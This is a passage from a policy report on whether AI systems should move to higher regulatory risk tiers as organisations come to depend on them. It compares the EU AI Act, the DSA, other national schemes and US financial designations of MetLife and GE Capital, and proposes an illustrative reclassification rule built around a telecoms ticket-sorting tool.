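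The exemption is reasonable for manufacturers, who would otherwise have to rebuild products they designed under earlier rules, but it handles growing dependence badly. A ticket tool that an operator installed in 2024 and never altered could stay exempt no matter how many clerks left, even though staff have had longer to build their routines around it than around a newer tool.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

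The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. It classes the most powerful as having "systemic risk" and requires their developers to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test performance, number of registered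 end users and reach in the EU market.

A model counts as having a high impact through its reach once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is the Act's clearest provision for a model that becomes more important without changing, such as one that goes from 4,000 business customers to 12,000. But passing 10,000 settles only one item on the list. Before the model is put in the class, the Commission still has to decide that the model as a whole is comparable to the most advanced ones.

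The count also misses indirect reliance, as any count of direct dependents does. Suppose one model has 12,000 business users who mostly write advertisements, and another has 40, including the provider of the ticket tool, which serves 30 telecoms operators. The Act would presume a high impact for the first model. The provider, the operators and everyone who relies on their emergency lines would together count as one user of the second.

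Even if the Commission designated the second model, the ticket tool would stay in its low tier. The new duties would fall on the model's developer, which may not know the operators exist. An operator might benefit from safer training and better security, but nobody would have to give it a fallback.

### The Digital Services Act's user threshold

The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses a simpler test. A service qualifies for designation once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The DSA has covered ChatGPT as a very large online search engine since August.

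This procedure for changing tiers works better than anything in the AI Act. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, so the evidence is available even when no one suspects a problem. A service can also move down a tier, because the Commission ends its designation after it has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

The DSA's risk assessments cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public wellbeing. OpenAI will have to consider how ChatGPT affects an election campaign. But the assessments would help little at a company that has dismissed its translators because of ChatGPT, since they are not designed to find out how the company would manage during an outage.

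Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare how the two laws treat systemic risk. They draw on finance and the study of complex systems, where systemic risk usually means a failure that spreads through connected parts, and they distinguish four levels at which AI can cause it:

- **Single model.** Many organisations adopt the same model, and its errors reach all of them.
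- **Several models.** Different models fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data.
- **Model and platform.** A large platform builds in a model and spreads its harmful output or amplifies it through feedback.
- **Model and institution.** Governments, courts, police forces or financial firms build AI into important decisions.

The ticket tool could cause trouble at the first two levels, since rivals' tools share its model and different models can share mistakes.

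Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They object mainly that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination or false information can also spread widely through an ordinary model if enough organisations use it. They warn that a threshold based on computing power may miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while covering very large models that society hardly uses.

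This criticism is convincing on dependence, since computing power is fixed when training ends and reliance builds up only afterwards. The case for the DSA is weaker on this point. The DSA covers a wider range of harms, but a provider must look for them only once its service reaches 45 million people. A small system inside a power grid would fall outside both sets of rules on systemic risk.

### Other countries and AI companies

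Other schemes also set tiers mainly by use or capability, but they differ in what makes somebody look at a tier again.

| Scheme | Basis of the tier | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance for federal agencies | Whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | A change in the use, or an agency's own review |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | A score for the likely effects of a government decision | Scheduled reviews, and changes in what the system does or covers |
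| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Possible effects on life, safety or basic rights in listed areas | A new assessment by the company, or a government decision to add an area |
| AI companies' frontier safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | A more capable model, or a major change in how the company deploys it |

The US guidance, M-25-21, is a memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' own use of AI, so it would not apply to a private telecoms operator. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and provide human oversight.

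The words "principal basis" could make a system's tier change with how much people defer to its output. Suppose a federal agency ran the ticket tool. At launch, the tool suggests an order and a clerk decides which faults are urgent. Three years later, the tool's list goes straight to the engineers' phones, so its output has become the principal basis for deciding which emergency line they repair first. A careful official would now call the tool high-impact, although neither the tool nor its purpose has changed. But deference is only part of dependence. An agency could follow the tool's list every day and still have 20 clerks ready to replace it.

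Canada's directive applies to automated systems that help federal departments make administrative decisions. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system's effects on matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and about whether those effects are reversible. The score places the system at one of four levels. Departments must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A department that quietly lost staff would therefore still have to do the scheduled review, though the score might stay the same. At the two highest levels, the department also needs a contingency plan or a backup in case the system is unavailable. This requirement addresses dependence directly, but a system that starts at a low level can lose its fallback before the department has a duty to keep one.

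South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare and transport, and the government can add other areas by decree. Companies must assess in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm their assessment. The law does not list telecoms, so the government would probably have to issue a decree before the ticket tool's tier could change.

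The companies' own frameworks take less account of dependence than any of these laws. GPT-6 Astra would have reached OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity even without customers, because the tier doesn't depend on how widely a model is used. OpenAI's framework provides for reassessing an existing model after a significant change in deployment, such as releasing its weights, but a gradual rise in the number of hospitals that cannot work without the model is not such a change.

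Some voluntary guidance for developers goes further. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tell developers to check whether a model could cause severe harm through correlated failures across high-stakes areas of use. A developer could hardly do this without finding out where its customers use the model. But Barrett and colleagues tie the check mainly to decisions about whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment, and customers can keep dismissing clerks for years after the last such decision.

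## Should dependence raise a system's tier?

Under the AI Act, the ticket tool stays in its low tier however many clerks leave. The case for moving it up has four premises:

1. A tier should track expected harm.
2. Dependence raises the harm that a given failure causes.
3. Dependence can grow while a system's purpose and capability stay the same.
4. The people who create dependence do not bear its full cost.

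If the first three premises are true, a tier fixed at deployment will understate the harm wherever dependence grows. If the fourth is also true, individual users have too little reason to correct the problem, so someone else must. The argument does not establish who should carry the extra duties, or whether raising the tier works better than reducing the dependence.

### Predictability

Tiers also let companies know their duties in advance. A provider that builds a tool for the low tier may not keep the records that a higher tier demands. If the tool moves up a tier three years later because a customer has laid off its clerks and now depends on it, the provider cannot recreate those records.

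Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a threshold based on commercial users could identify models with "broad dependence that may pose systemic risk". But they point out that nobody can measure a model's impact until people are using it, and by then it is too late to ask the developer to handle its training data differently.

A rule can be predictable even if a system's tier can change. Online platforms know that reaching 45 million monthly users in the EU will bring extra duties, and they can track how close they are. An AI provider similarly needs to know what would move its system up a tier and what it would then have to do. Because a system could move up after it is deployed, there is good reason to choose duties that a company can take on at that point, such as giving notice before it retires a model.

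### Whether wide use makes a system safer

A tool with many users may fail less often, because users report faults and their fees pay for better engineering. ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI had missed it in its own tests. If failures become less frequent quickly enough as use grows, expected harm could fall even as each failure does more damage.

Outages would have to become much rarer to offset the loss of clerks. Suppose 15 clerks remained after the ticket tool's first year, and the chance of a five-day outage was 2 per cent a year. Such an outage would have left 2,500 tickets unsorted, so the expected backlog was 50 tickets a year. With 3 clerks, the same outage would leave 8,500 unsorted. To keep the expected backlog at 50, the chance of an outage would have to fall below 0.6 per cent, a cut of about 70 per cent. A good provider might manage that for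 outages caused by engineering faults, but better engineering won't prevent one caused by a government ban on the model.

Wide use doesn't always expose faults quickly either. Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years before anyone disclosed it, although much of the web relied on the software. Dependence can also grow without any increase in use. When the operator's 17 clerks left, the tool had no new users to report bugs, and there were 17 fewer people who might have spotted a misfiled ticket.

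### Reliance that somebody could have foreseen

Regulators can sometimes predict that people will depend on a system and set its tier accordingly from the first day, as the AI Act does for tools that rank emergency calls. If they did the same for every tool sold as a replacement for staff, they would have less need to move systems between tiers later.

Suppose 100 operators buy ticket tools and 30 of them will eventually have too few clerks to cope without the tool. If the regulator puts all 100 tools in a high tier at launch, 70 operators and their providers will have duties they never needed, but leaving them all in the low tier would miss 30 dangerous cases. Even with an accurate forecast of 30 per cent, the regulator would still need to know which operators will become dependent and in which year. Both depend on retirements, budgets and decisions by managers who may not work there yet.

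Foresight is more useful for deciding what to record. An operator can note at launch how many tickets its staff can sort by hand, so that any later decline is easy to see. The designers of GPS in 1973 would have found it much harder to foresee that phone networks would use the satellites as clocks.

### Who should bear the duty

The operator saves money when its clerks leave, but much of the cost of an outage falls on people whose phones don't work. With some invented figures, the gap looks like this:

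| | For the operator | For everyone, including the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a five-day outage | €2 million | €50 million |
| Expected yearly cost at a 2% chance | €40,000 | €1 million |
| Yearly saving from 17 salaries of €40,000 | €680,000 | €680,000 |

The operator gains €640,000 a year by letting the clerks go, while everyone together loses €320,000. Even careful managers could make this choice, because it is right given the costs they face. But if the chance of an outage were 1 per cent, the expected cost to everyone would fall to €500,000 and losing the clerks would be worth the risk, so some dependence is acceptable in exchange for cheaper work.

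Rival operators can make each other's backup plans less reliable without realizing it. Each may plan to hire temporary clerks during an outage, but if they all rely on the same model, they will all be looking for clerks in the same week.

Someone could accept all this and still object that a higher tier for the tool would put much of the compliance cost on the wrong company. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties fall on providers, but the operator bought the tool, dismissed the clerks and kept the savings. The provider did none of those things and cannot rehire the clerks.

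The objection is right about the clerks, but it doesn't cover every kind of failure. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That is the operator when a fallback is missing, but probably the developer when the model has an error, because the developer can fix it once instead of leaving 30 operators to discover it separately. Providers can also encourage dependence, for instance by making it hard to export old tickets.

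| Party | What it controls | Duty that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Staffing, drills and how far it builds the tool into its work | Keep a working fallback |
| Tool's provider | Updates, choice of model and export of data | Announce changes and help customers leave |
| Model's developer | Errors that reach every customer | Test for them, and give notice before retiring the model |
| Public authority | Power to collect information from the other three | Find out how many operators would fail together |

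The caller with a dead line isn't in the table, because that person chose neither the tool nor the staffing. The deployer's choice to rely on the system is a good reason for giving the deployer duties, but not a good one for leaving the matter to the deployer's judgement.

### MetLife's successful challenge

American financial regulators have tried to base companies' duties on the damage their failure would do. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators led by the treasury secretary. The council can, by a two-thirds vote, place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It can do this even if the company hasn't changed its business or broken any rule.

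The council designated four companies in this way, and one of them, the insurer MetLife, went to court. MetLife had sent the council more than 21,000 pages of material and met its staff 12 times before the council voted nine to one in December 2014 to designate it.

Much of the argument was about likelihood. The council had asked what would happen if MetLife got into severe financial trouble, but declined to estimate how likely that was. Macey (2015), testifying to a House committee, objected that this contradicted a basic principle of risk regulation. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) replied in a court brief that the council had asked the right question. Both positions have some merit. If a tier is meant to track expected harm, it has to account for likelihood, but nobody could have reliably estimated the chance of MetLife's collapse.

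Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found that the council had promised in its published guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was, then abandoned that guidance without admitting the change. It had added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would actually lose. It had also refused to deduct $48.7 billion for collateral or to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed within days, according to Dechert's *MetLife opinion turns the tables on FSOC*, but dropped the case in 2018 under a new administration.

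The ruling was based partly on the council's departure from its own guidance, so it does not establish that every designation needs a probability estimate. Its criticism of the loss figures applies more easily to AI. Collyer objected that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." Collateral limits a lender's loss much as a fallback limits an operator's, so a regulator that counted a model's dependents without checking their fallbacks would repeat the council's mistake.

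Her point about cost can be tested on the ticket tool. Suppose a higher tier costs everyone involved €300,000 a year and halves the expected harm. If the chance of an outage is 2 per cent, the higher tier prevents €500,000 of harm and is worth its cost, but at 1 per cent it prevents only €250,000 and isn't, even though the operator is equally dependent. Strong dependence is therefore a reason to review a tier, but it isn't enough to decide the outcome of the review.

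### General Electric's way off the list

GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, took a different approach. When the council designated it in July 2013, it was lending to 57 million American consumers and was the country's largest issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing. Money market funds held a lot of that paper, and the council feared that trouble at GE Capital could start a run on the funds.

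GE Capital then sold most of its business. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) recorded these changes when it lifted the designation in June 2016:

| | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper outstanding | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Less than 0.1% |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Lending to US consumers | 57 million customers | None |

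Better Markets' *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016) called this proof that the law was working. Jacob Lew, then treasury secretary, described designation as "a two-way process", according to *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. But it is uncertain how much of the change designation caused. It was not among GE's four main reasons for leaving these businesses, which included good prices for the assets and a harder market for large lenders without deposits. A company might not want to admit that a regulator had pushed it, though, and GE Capital's chief executive described the plan as one to "shrink the company and reduce our risk profile", according to American Banker's *GE Capital asks regulators to rescind SIFI label*.

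People who worry that companies will stay below a threshold are usually worried about companies evading it. A provider might turn away its 10,000th business customer, or split into two companies with 5,000 customers each. GE Capital did something like this split when it separated its consumer lender, Synchrony, with $87 billion of assets. Such a split can make a financial system safer, because one lender may survive the other's bankruptcy, but two AI companies that run the same model will still make the same mistakes.

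So avoiding a threshold is harmful when the threshold measures something other than harm. If it measured withdrawal loss, the operator could get below it by rehiring clerks, and the provider could help by making its tool easier to replace. A regulator should welcome either change. The council now proposes to tell a company, before designating it, what would remove the threat. It must also review every designation at least once a year. Without that review, GE Capital would have had less reason to finish removing the threat it posed.

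### Success, incumbents and rescue

A provider could fairly complain that it faces more paperwork because it built a reliable tool. MetLife argued that being designated systemically important would cost it billions of dollars and force it to raise prices and leave some markets. In AI, the worst result would be operators switching from a dependable tool to a less reliable one in a lower tier.

A regulator could avoid this by imposing the same duties on every tool used for the same job, but that would favour big providers. If compliance costs €1 million a year, a provider with 500 customers can cover it by charging each €2,000, while a provider with five would have to charge each €200,000. Imposing the duties only on the largest provider would instead favour its rivals, which would avoid the cost. Company size is also an unreliable guide to importance. Bommasani and colleagues warn that small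 developers can build very influential models, and give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

Duties on the operator distort this market least. For example, a rule that the operator must be able to sort urgent tickets by hand costs the operator the same whichever tool it buys.

If a government designates a company as indispensable, lenders may also conclude that it will never let the company fail. They will then lend cheaply and ask few questions, and the company can take risks at the public's expense, a problem economists call moral hazard. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Make It Harder to Label Non-Banks 'Too-Big-To-Fail'* (2026) reflects this worry, though one legal purpose of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which makes these designations, is to end expectations of rescue.

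The expectation of a rescue would remain even if the label were removed. In July, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh criticised past bailouts but did not rule out future ones (Williams, 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*). Governments rescue companies because their failure would hurt too many people, whether or not those companies are on a list. The Pentagon kept using Claude after calling its maker a security risk, which suggests that an official label counts for little when there is no replacement.

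Dodd-Frank requires designated companies to plan for their own orderly failure. An AI provider could similarly plan for another company to take over its model and servers, so that its shareholders lost their money while the ticket tool kept working. This would be difficult, since the new company would also need the staff and permissions, but it would weaken the case for a bailout.

Customers may create more moral hazard than lenders. When the operator learns that regulators now supervise its tool, it may feel safe enough to let the last 3 clerks go. The higher tier would then increase the dependence that led to it, so a duty on the provider needs a matching duty on the operator. British finance works this way, since firms must still manage the suppliers that regulators have designated.

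### Proposals to treat AI developers as systemically important

Politicians and researchers have begun to describe AI companies as systemically important, but they mean different things by it. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Senate, would tax "systemically important AI activity". A tax might compensate the public for a risk, but it would not give any operator a fallback.

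In June 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act*. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* would make financial companies report how much debt and equity they hold in AI developers, chip makers and data centres. The reports would show who would lose money if AI shares collapsed. A bank with no such holdings would have nothing to report, even if it used one developer's model to approve every payment.

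The most direct argument for designation comes from Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Before the first UK designations, she argued that an outage at a major technology supplier could be extremely damaging to finance and that the government was leaving its powers unused, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. Her reasoning would cover an AI developer once enough banks could not work without it.

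Bommasani and colleagues favour impact-based thresholds in principle, but they also supply the best practical arguments against raising a system's tier because of dependence. Developers may not know who uses their models, especially if anyone can download them. Companies also can't be trusted to decide whether a rule applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI law that left this decision to the companies it regulated, few of which declared anything. Dependence is especially open to this problem because the operator is often the only party that knows how many clerks it has left.

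American officials have considered a different form of oversight. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a watchdog similar to Finra, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, according to Claims Journal (2026). Days later, Lawfare recounts, news emerged that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar plan. It was unclear in July what the body would assess. If it examined only the most advanced models, it would miss an older model that 30 telecoms operators could not do without.

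### Limiting dependence and leaving the tier alone

One could accept all four premises and still reach a different conclusion. If the problem is that the operator can no longer manage without the tool, the obvious remedy is to make sure the operator can. The tool could then stay in its low tier, and its provider would have no new paperwork.

The council's current plans for finance follow a similar logic. In the Federal Register (2026), it proposes to work first through existing regulators to address risky activities across a whole market, and to name individual companies only if that fails. It would also weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely a company is to fall into distress, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell connects to the MetLife ruling. But it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, which is a sensible compromise between Macey and his critics.

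The proposal largely restores a policy that the council adopted in 2019 and dropped in 2023, so American companies have faced three changes of direction in seven years. It is not yet final. The council was still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and in September it voted only on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

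Insurers and asset managers welcomed a change that would make designation "all but impossible", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). Three campaign groups opposed the change in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* because it would make risky firms harder to designate. The council has already gone more than a decade without designating a company, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

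Regulating activities first makes sense only if an agency actually regulates them. The council can formally recommend reforms to other agencies, but it used that power once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. A telecoms regulator could act more directly by requiring every operator with emergency lines to keep enough staff for the urgent tickets, whatever software the operator uses.

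This approach can save more than it costs. Rehiring seven clerks would cost the operator €280,000 a year and cut the backlog from a five-day outage by 41 per cent. If the harm fell in proportion and the chance of an outage were 2 per cent, everyone together would save about €410,000 a year. But the operator's share would be only about €16,000, so it won't rehire the clerks unless somebody requires it to.

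Somebody must therefore decide which operators need a fallback and check that they still have one. If the rule covers every operator from the first day, nobody has to track dependence, but operators must keep clerks even where an outage would be harmless. If it covers only operators where an outage would do serious harm, the regulator has to measure dependence and add duties as it rises. This is very close to reclassification, except that the regulator classifies the operator's use of the tool rather than the tool itself.

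Adding ticket tools to the AI Act's high-risk list would reclassify every operator's tool at once. Treating each use separately avoids this and is also the better remedy for outages and withdrawal, where the main problem is that nobody can take over the tool's work.

Having staff on standby helps much less with errors that nobody notices. The operator could have 20 clerks ready while the tool misfiles reports of dead emergency lines as slow broadband, and nobody would call them in because the tool would appear to be working. Catching such errors requires regular tests of the tool and someone with a duty to run them.

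## How a reclassification rule could work

A regulator that wants to add duties as reliance grows needs a trigger for reassessing a system. The telecoms operator is unlikely to ask for a review, since its ticket tool works well and it saves money each time a clerk leaves. Existing rules contain four possible triggers: a scheduled review, a numerical threshold, a listed event, and an official decision about one named supplier.

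### Four triggers for a review

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, expects firms to check which of their services are important at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. A company can't avoid the yearly deadline, which applies even if nobody suspects a problem. But the company can resubmit last year's answers, and even an honest review may come almost a year after the change that matters.

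A numerical threshold works faster if somebody already publishes the figure, as online platforms do with their user numbers. Companies can tell when they are approaching a threshold, which helps them plan for it but also helps them stay below it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that firms may break up or rebrand a system to avoid a threshold without making it much less harmful. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes triggers linked to how widely companies deploy AI, and accepts that companies may game the figures they report. It recommends auditable records, outside checks and regular revision of the thresholds.

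The listed events might include a serious outage, a new connection to a critical function and the removal of a fallback. An outage is the easiest to prove, but by then the harm has happened. A new connection usually leaves a trace, because a programmer has to make it. The removal of a fallback matters most for the ticket tool. It is also the easiest to miss, because it can happen one clerk at a time.

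A rule can deal with gradual change by defining the event as crossing a threshold. Suppose the operator must notify its regulator when its clerks can sort fewer than half of a day's tickets by hand. The eleventh departure leaves 9 clerks, who can sort 900 of the 2,000 tickets, or 45 per cent. If the 17 clerks left at even intervals over 36 months, the eleventh would have left after about 23 months (36 × 11 ÷ 17). The regulator would have heard about a year before the operator was down to 3 clerks.

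In case-by-case designation, officials decide whether to designate one supplier at a time. They can consider anything relevant, and there is no fixed threshold that a supplier can stay below to avoid designation. British financial regulators also watch for suppliers that do not yet meet the test for designation but may do so as their use spreads (Bank of England, 2024). However, each case takes about six months from the regulators' recommendation. Officials can handle only a few at a time and would probably never review one operator's ticket tool.

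| Trigger | Speed | Evidence needed | Predictability | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Up to a year late, if yearly | A fresh look at the facts | High | The date is hard to avoid, but a careless answer is easy |
| Numerical threshold | Fast where figures exist | One reliable count | High | Easy for a company that can split a product or stop counting |
| Listed event | Days or weeks | A report from whoever knows | High if the definition is precise | Easy if nobody reports it |
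| Case-by-case designation | About six months per case | A full investigation | Low | Hard |

The best rule would probably combine several methods. Listed events give the earliest warning, a yearly review catches what nobody reported, and designation suits the few suppliers that whole industries share. A numerical threshold is most useful for deciding which systems to examine more closely.

### Who would supply the information

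Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that governments ask the companies that host models for user numbers, volume of use by industry and minutes of downtime per month. They say the industry figures could help governments spot over-reliance in critical sectors. They also acknowledge the objections that users expect privacy, that rivals could use the figures to find gaps in the market, and that competition already rewards hosts for avoiding downtime.

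Governments could start with voluntary requests for data, or take powers like those of the UK's statistics office, which can require businesses to answer its surveys. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes another source, official registers of models. Progress since then seems slow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes data on where organisations use models as limited and often pieced together from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries.

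Even complete figures from hosts would not show how many clerks an operator has left, so the deployer has to supply that number. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, calls for inventories of AI dependencies. An entry for the ticket tool could list just the product, the job it does, who relies on that job, how long the operator took to restore the work in its last test, and the date of the test.

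### A two-step rule

The rule below is this report's own illustration. No government has adopted it, and its weights and limits are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to check.

The rule applies separately to each use of a system in each organisation. An operator that keeps its clerks therefore stays in the low tier even if a rival with the same tool has dismissed all of its own. The Federal Reserve and other American banking regulators similarly note in their guidance on suppliers that an activity that is critical for one bank may not be critical for another.

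Step one is a cheap screen, and it borrows from the way British regulators look for critical suppliers. According to the Bank of England, they begin with how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are to the financial system. Here, each dependent adds points according to what an interruption to its work could do:

- **1 point** if it would mostly be an inconvenience.
- **100 points** if it would cost a lot of money.
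- **10,000 points** if it could endanger life or health.

A use that scores at least 10,000 goes on to step two. It reaches that score if it is vital to one dependent, or if losing it would be costly for 100 or mildly inconvenient for 10,000. Unlike the criticality score for open-source projects, this count does not include activity. It also leaves out fallbacks, because checking them is the slow and expensive part.

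Step two compares the time the organisation took, in a test, to restore the work without the system against the longest interruption that dependents can tolerate. If the restoration took longer, the use moves to the higher tier unless the organisation can show that it shouldn't.

### Impact tolerance

The limit in step two is based on the "impact tolerance" in British financial regulation. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines this as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". A firm must express its tolerance as a length of time, though it can add other measures, such as a minimum share of normal capacity.

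A firm can find its tolerance by imagining longer and longer interruptions until any further disruption would endanger the firm, the stability of the financial system or, for an insurer, its policyholders. If that point comes after five days, the firm has to set its tolerance at no more than five days. The limit must hold at the busiest times as well as on ordinary days.

Firms assume that a disruption will happen and disregard its cause and probability. This approach suits AI because nobody has good figures on how likely a provider is to withdraw a model. But likelihood still affects whether a higher tier is worth its cost, so the rule has to take it into account when the organisation contests the result.

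The British approach lets banks set their own tolerances, but this would not transfer well to the telecoms operator. A bank has good reason to fear for its own survival, whereas the operator bears only a small part of the harm from an outage and would be tempted to choose a generous tolerance. The telecoms regulator should set the tolerance instead.

Both times in step two concern the work, so an untested plan does not count. This condition comes from *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), the closest existing proposal to the rule. Shelby argues that a manual fallback is "fictional" if the organisation no longer has the staff or skills to use it. Testing need not be dangerous or expensive, since the PRA accepts simulations as well as tests on live systems. The operator's clerks could sort a copy of yesterday's tickets by hand while the tool sorts today's.

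### The ticket tool at launch and three years later

Suppose the telecoms regulator requires every report of a fault on an emergency line to be sorted within four hours. The operator has 8 repair depots and 30 business customers, and one emergency call service relies on its lines. At launch, a late repair would only inconvenience the business customers. By the third year, the operator has promised them that an engineer will receive their ticket within an hour, and breaking that promise would be expensive.

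| | At launch | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Repair depots | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Business customers | 30 × 1 = 30 | 30 × 100 = 3,000 |
| Emergency call service | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 |
| **Step one: points (10,000 needed)** | **10,038** | **13,008** |
| Tested time to restore the work | 1 hour | 240 hours |
| Longest tolerable interruption | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| **Step two: result** | **Low tier** | **Higher tier** |

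The tool passes the screen on both dates, so the operator has to hold a drill even at launch. About 83 tickets arrive every hour (2,000 ÷ 24). In the launch drill, the clerks need an hour to organise themselves, while 83 tickets pile up. After that, 20 clerks together sort 83 tickets an hour, as fast as new ones arrive, so no ticket waits much longer than an hour.

In the drill three years later, the 3 remaining clerks sort 12.5 tickets an hour (300 ÷ 24). After four hours, 333 tickets have arrived and the clerks have sorted at most 50. A report of a dead emergency line could be among the other 283. Sorting by hand therefore doesn't restore the work, and the operator has to rely on a replacement tool, which takes ten days to connect and check, 60 times the four-hour limit.

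The one-hour promise to business customers is stricter than the four-hour limit, but the operator can pay them compensation if it breaks the promise. It would be odd for a generous promise to push a company into a higher tier.

Shelby's method leads to the same answer without numbers. It sorts a company's AI systems by how critical they are and by whether the company could substitute them, carry on in a reduced way without them, or do neither. The ticket tool starts in Tier 2, for critical systems with a workable fallback, and ends in Tier 1, for critical systems without one. Shelby's own example is a customer service assistant that would drift towards Tier 1 if the company cut too many staff from the contact centre backing it up. Shelby leaves a numerical measure of substitutability to future work, and comparing the two times could serve as one.

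### Failures that nobody notices

An outage is obvious, so companies start timing the recovery at once, but when the tool gives wrong answers, the work is failing before anyone begins to fix it. Shelby argues that the usual focus on outages will miss these failures, and wants companies to decide in advance how inaccurate a system can become before they treat it as having failed. British rules cover this better than Shelby suggests, because the Prudential Regulation Authority says a service running without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance.

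Suppose the operator's only check on the ticket tool is a nightly run of 500 old tickets with known answers. A bad update could go unnoticed for 24 hours. If restoring the earlier version takes another hour, the total is 25 hours, far over the 4-hour limit.

Running the test every three hours would cut the total to 4 hours, but it would also mean sorting 4,000 test tickets a day, twice the number of real ones. The operator could reduce that to 800 by using only 100 old tickets each time, but a smaller sample would miss smaller changes. No version of the test would catch errors on kinds of faults that the old tickets don't include.

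### Three hard cases

ChatGPT's 159 million monthly users in the EU would exceed the step-one threshold many thousands of times over. But casual use would not pass step two and would stay in the low tier, because a person who wants a recipe can switch to another chatbot within minutes and could manage without one for days. A hospital that runs its admissions through ChatGPT would have a separate entry and might well get a different result.

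The rule can still go wrong here because it checks each dependent against a limit but doesn't add up small losses. If a tenth of those users lost ten minutes each on the day of an outage, the total would be 2.65 million hours, even though nobody was in danger. The users might also overwhelm the rival chatbots by moving to them all at once. The Bank of England allows for this problem among financial suppliers by asking whether alternatives exist and have enough capacity.

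A small company makes a model that allocates blood supplies to hospitals in one region, and the regional blood service is its only customer. Under the rule, the blood service alone counts for 10,000 points, enough to reach step two. If hospitals can tolerate an interruption of at most 12 hours but planners needed 30 hours to allocate the blood by hand in their last drill, the use moves to a higher risk tier.

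The result depends on the weight given to a vital dependent, however. If officials had set it at 9,000 points, the model would have gone no further than the screen, unless they also counted the hospitals. The company might also abandon its only customer because the new duties cost more than the contract brings in, which would cause the loss the rule is meant to prevent. That is a good reason to put most of the duties in such a case on the blood service.

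Suppose a developer sells its model only to three software vendors, which build it into tools for 30 telecoms operators. The rule can put each operator in the correct risk tier even if nobody knows which model the tools use, because a drill tests the operator's work, not the model. But the rule can't show that all 30 operators would fail together if the model failed.

Tested replacement times are too optimistic when many operators rely on the same model and must replace it at once. For example, 30 operators may each have shown that they can install a replacement tool in ten days with the new vendor's help. If the vendor has enough engineers to help only 5 operators at a time, the last group will not have its replacement until day 60 (30 ÷ 5 × 10). A regulator can identify which operators share a model only by combining the operators' reports of which product they use with the vendors' reports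 of which model is in it.

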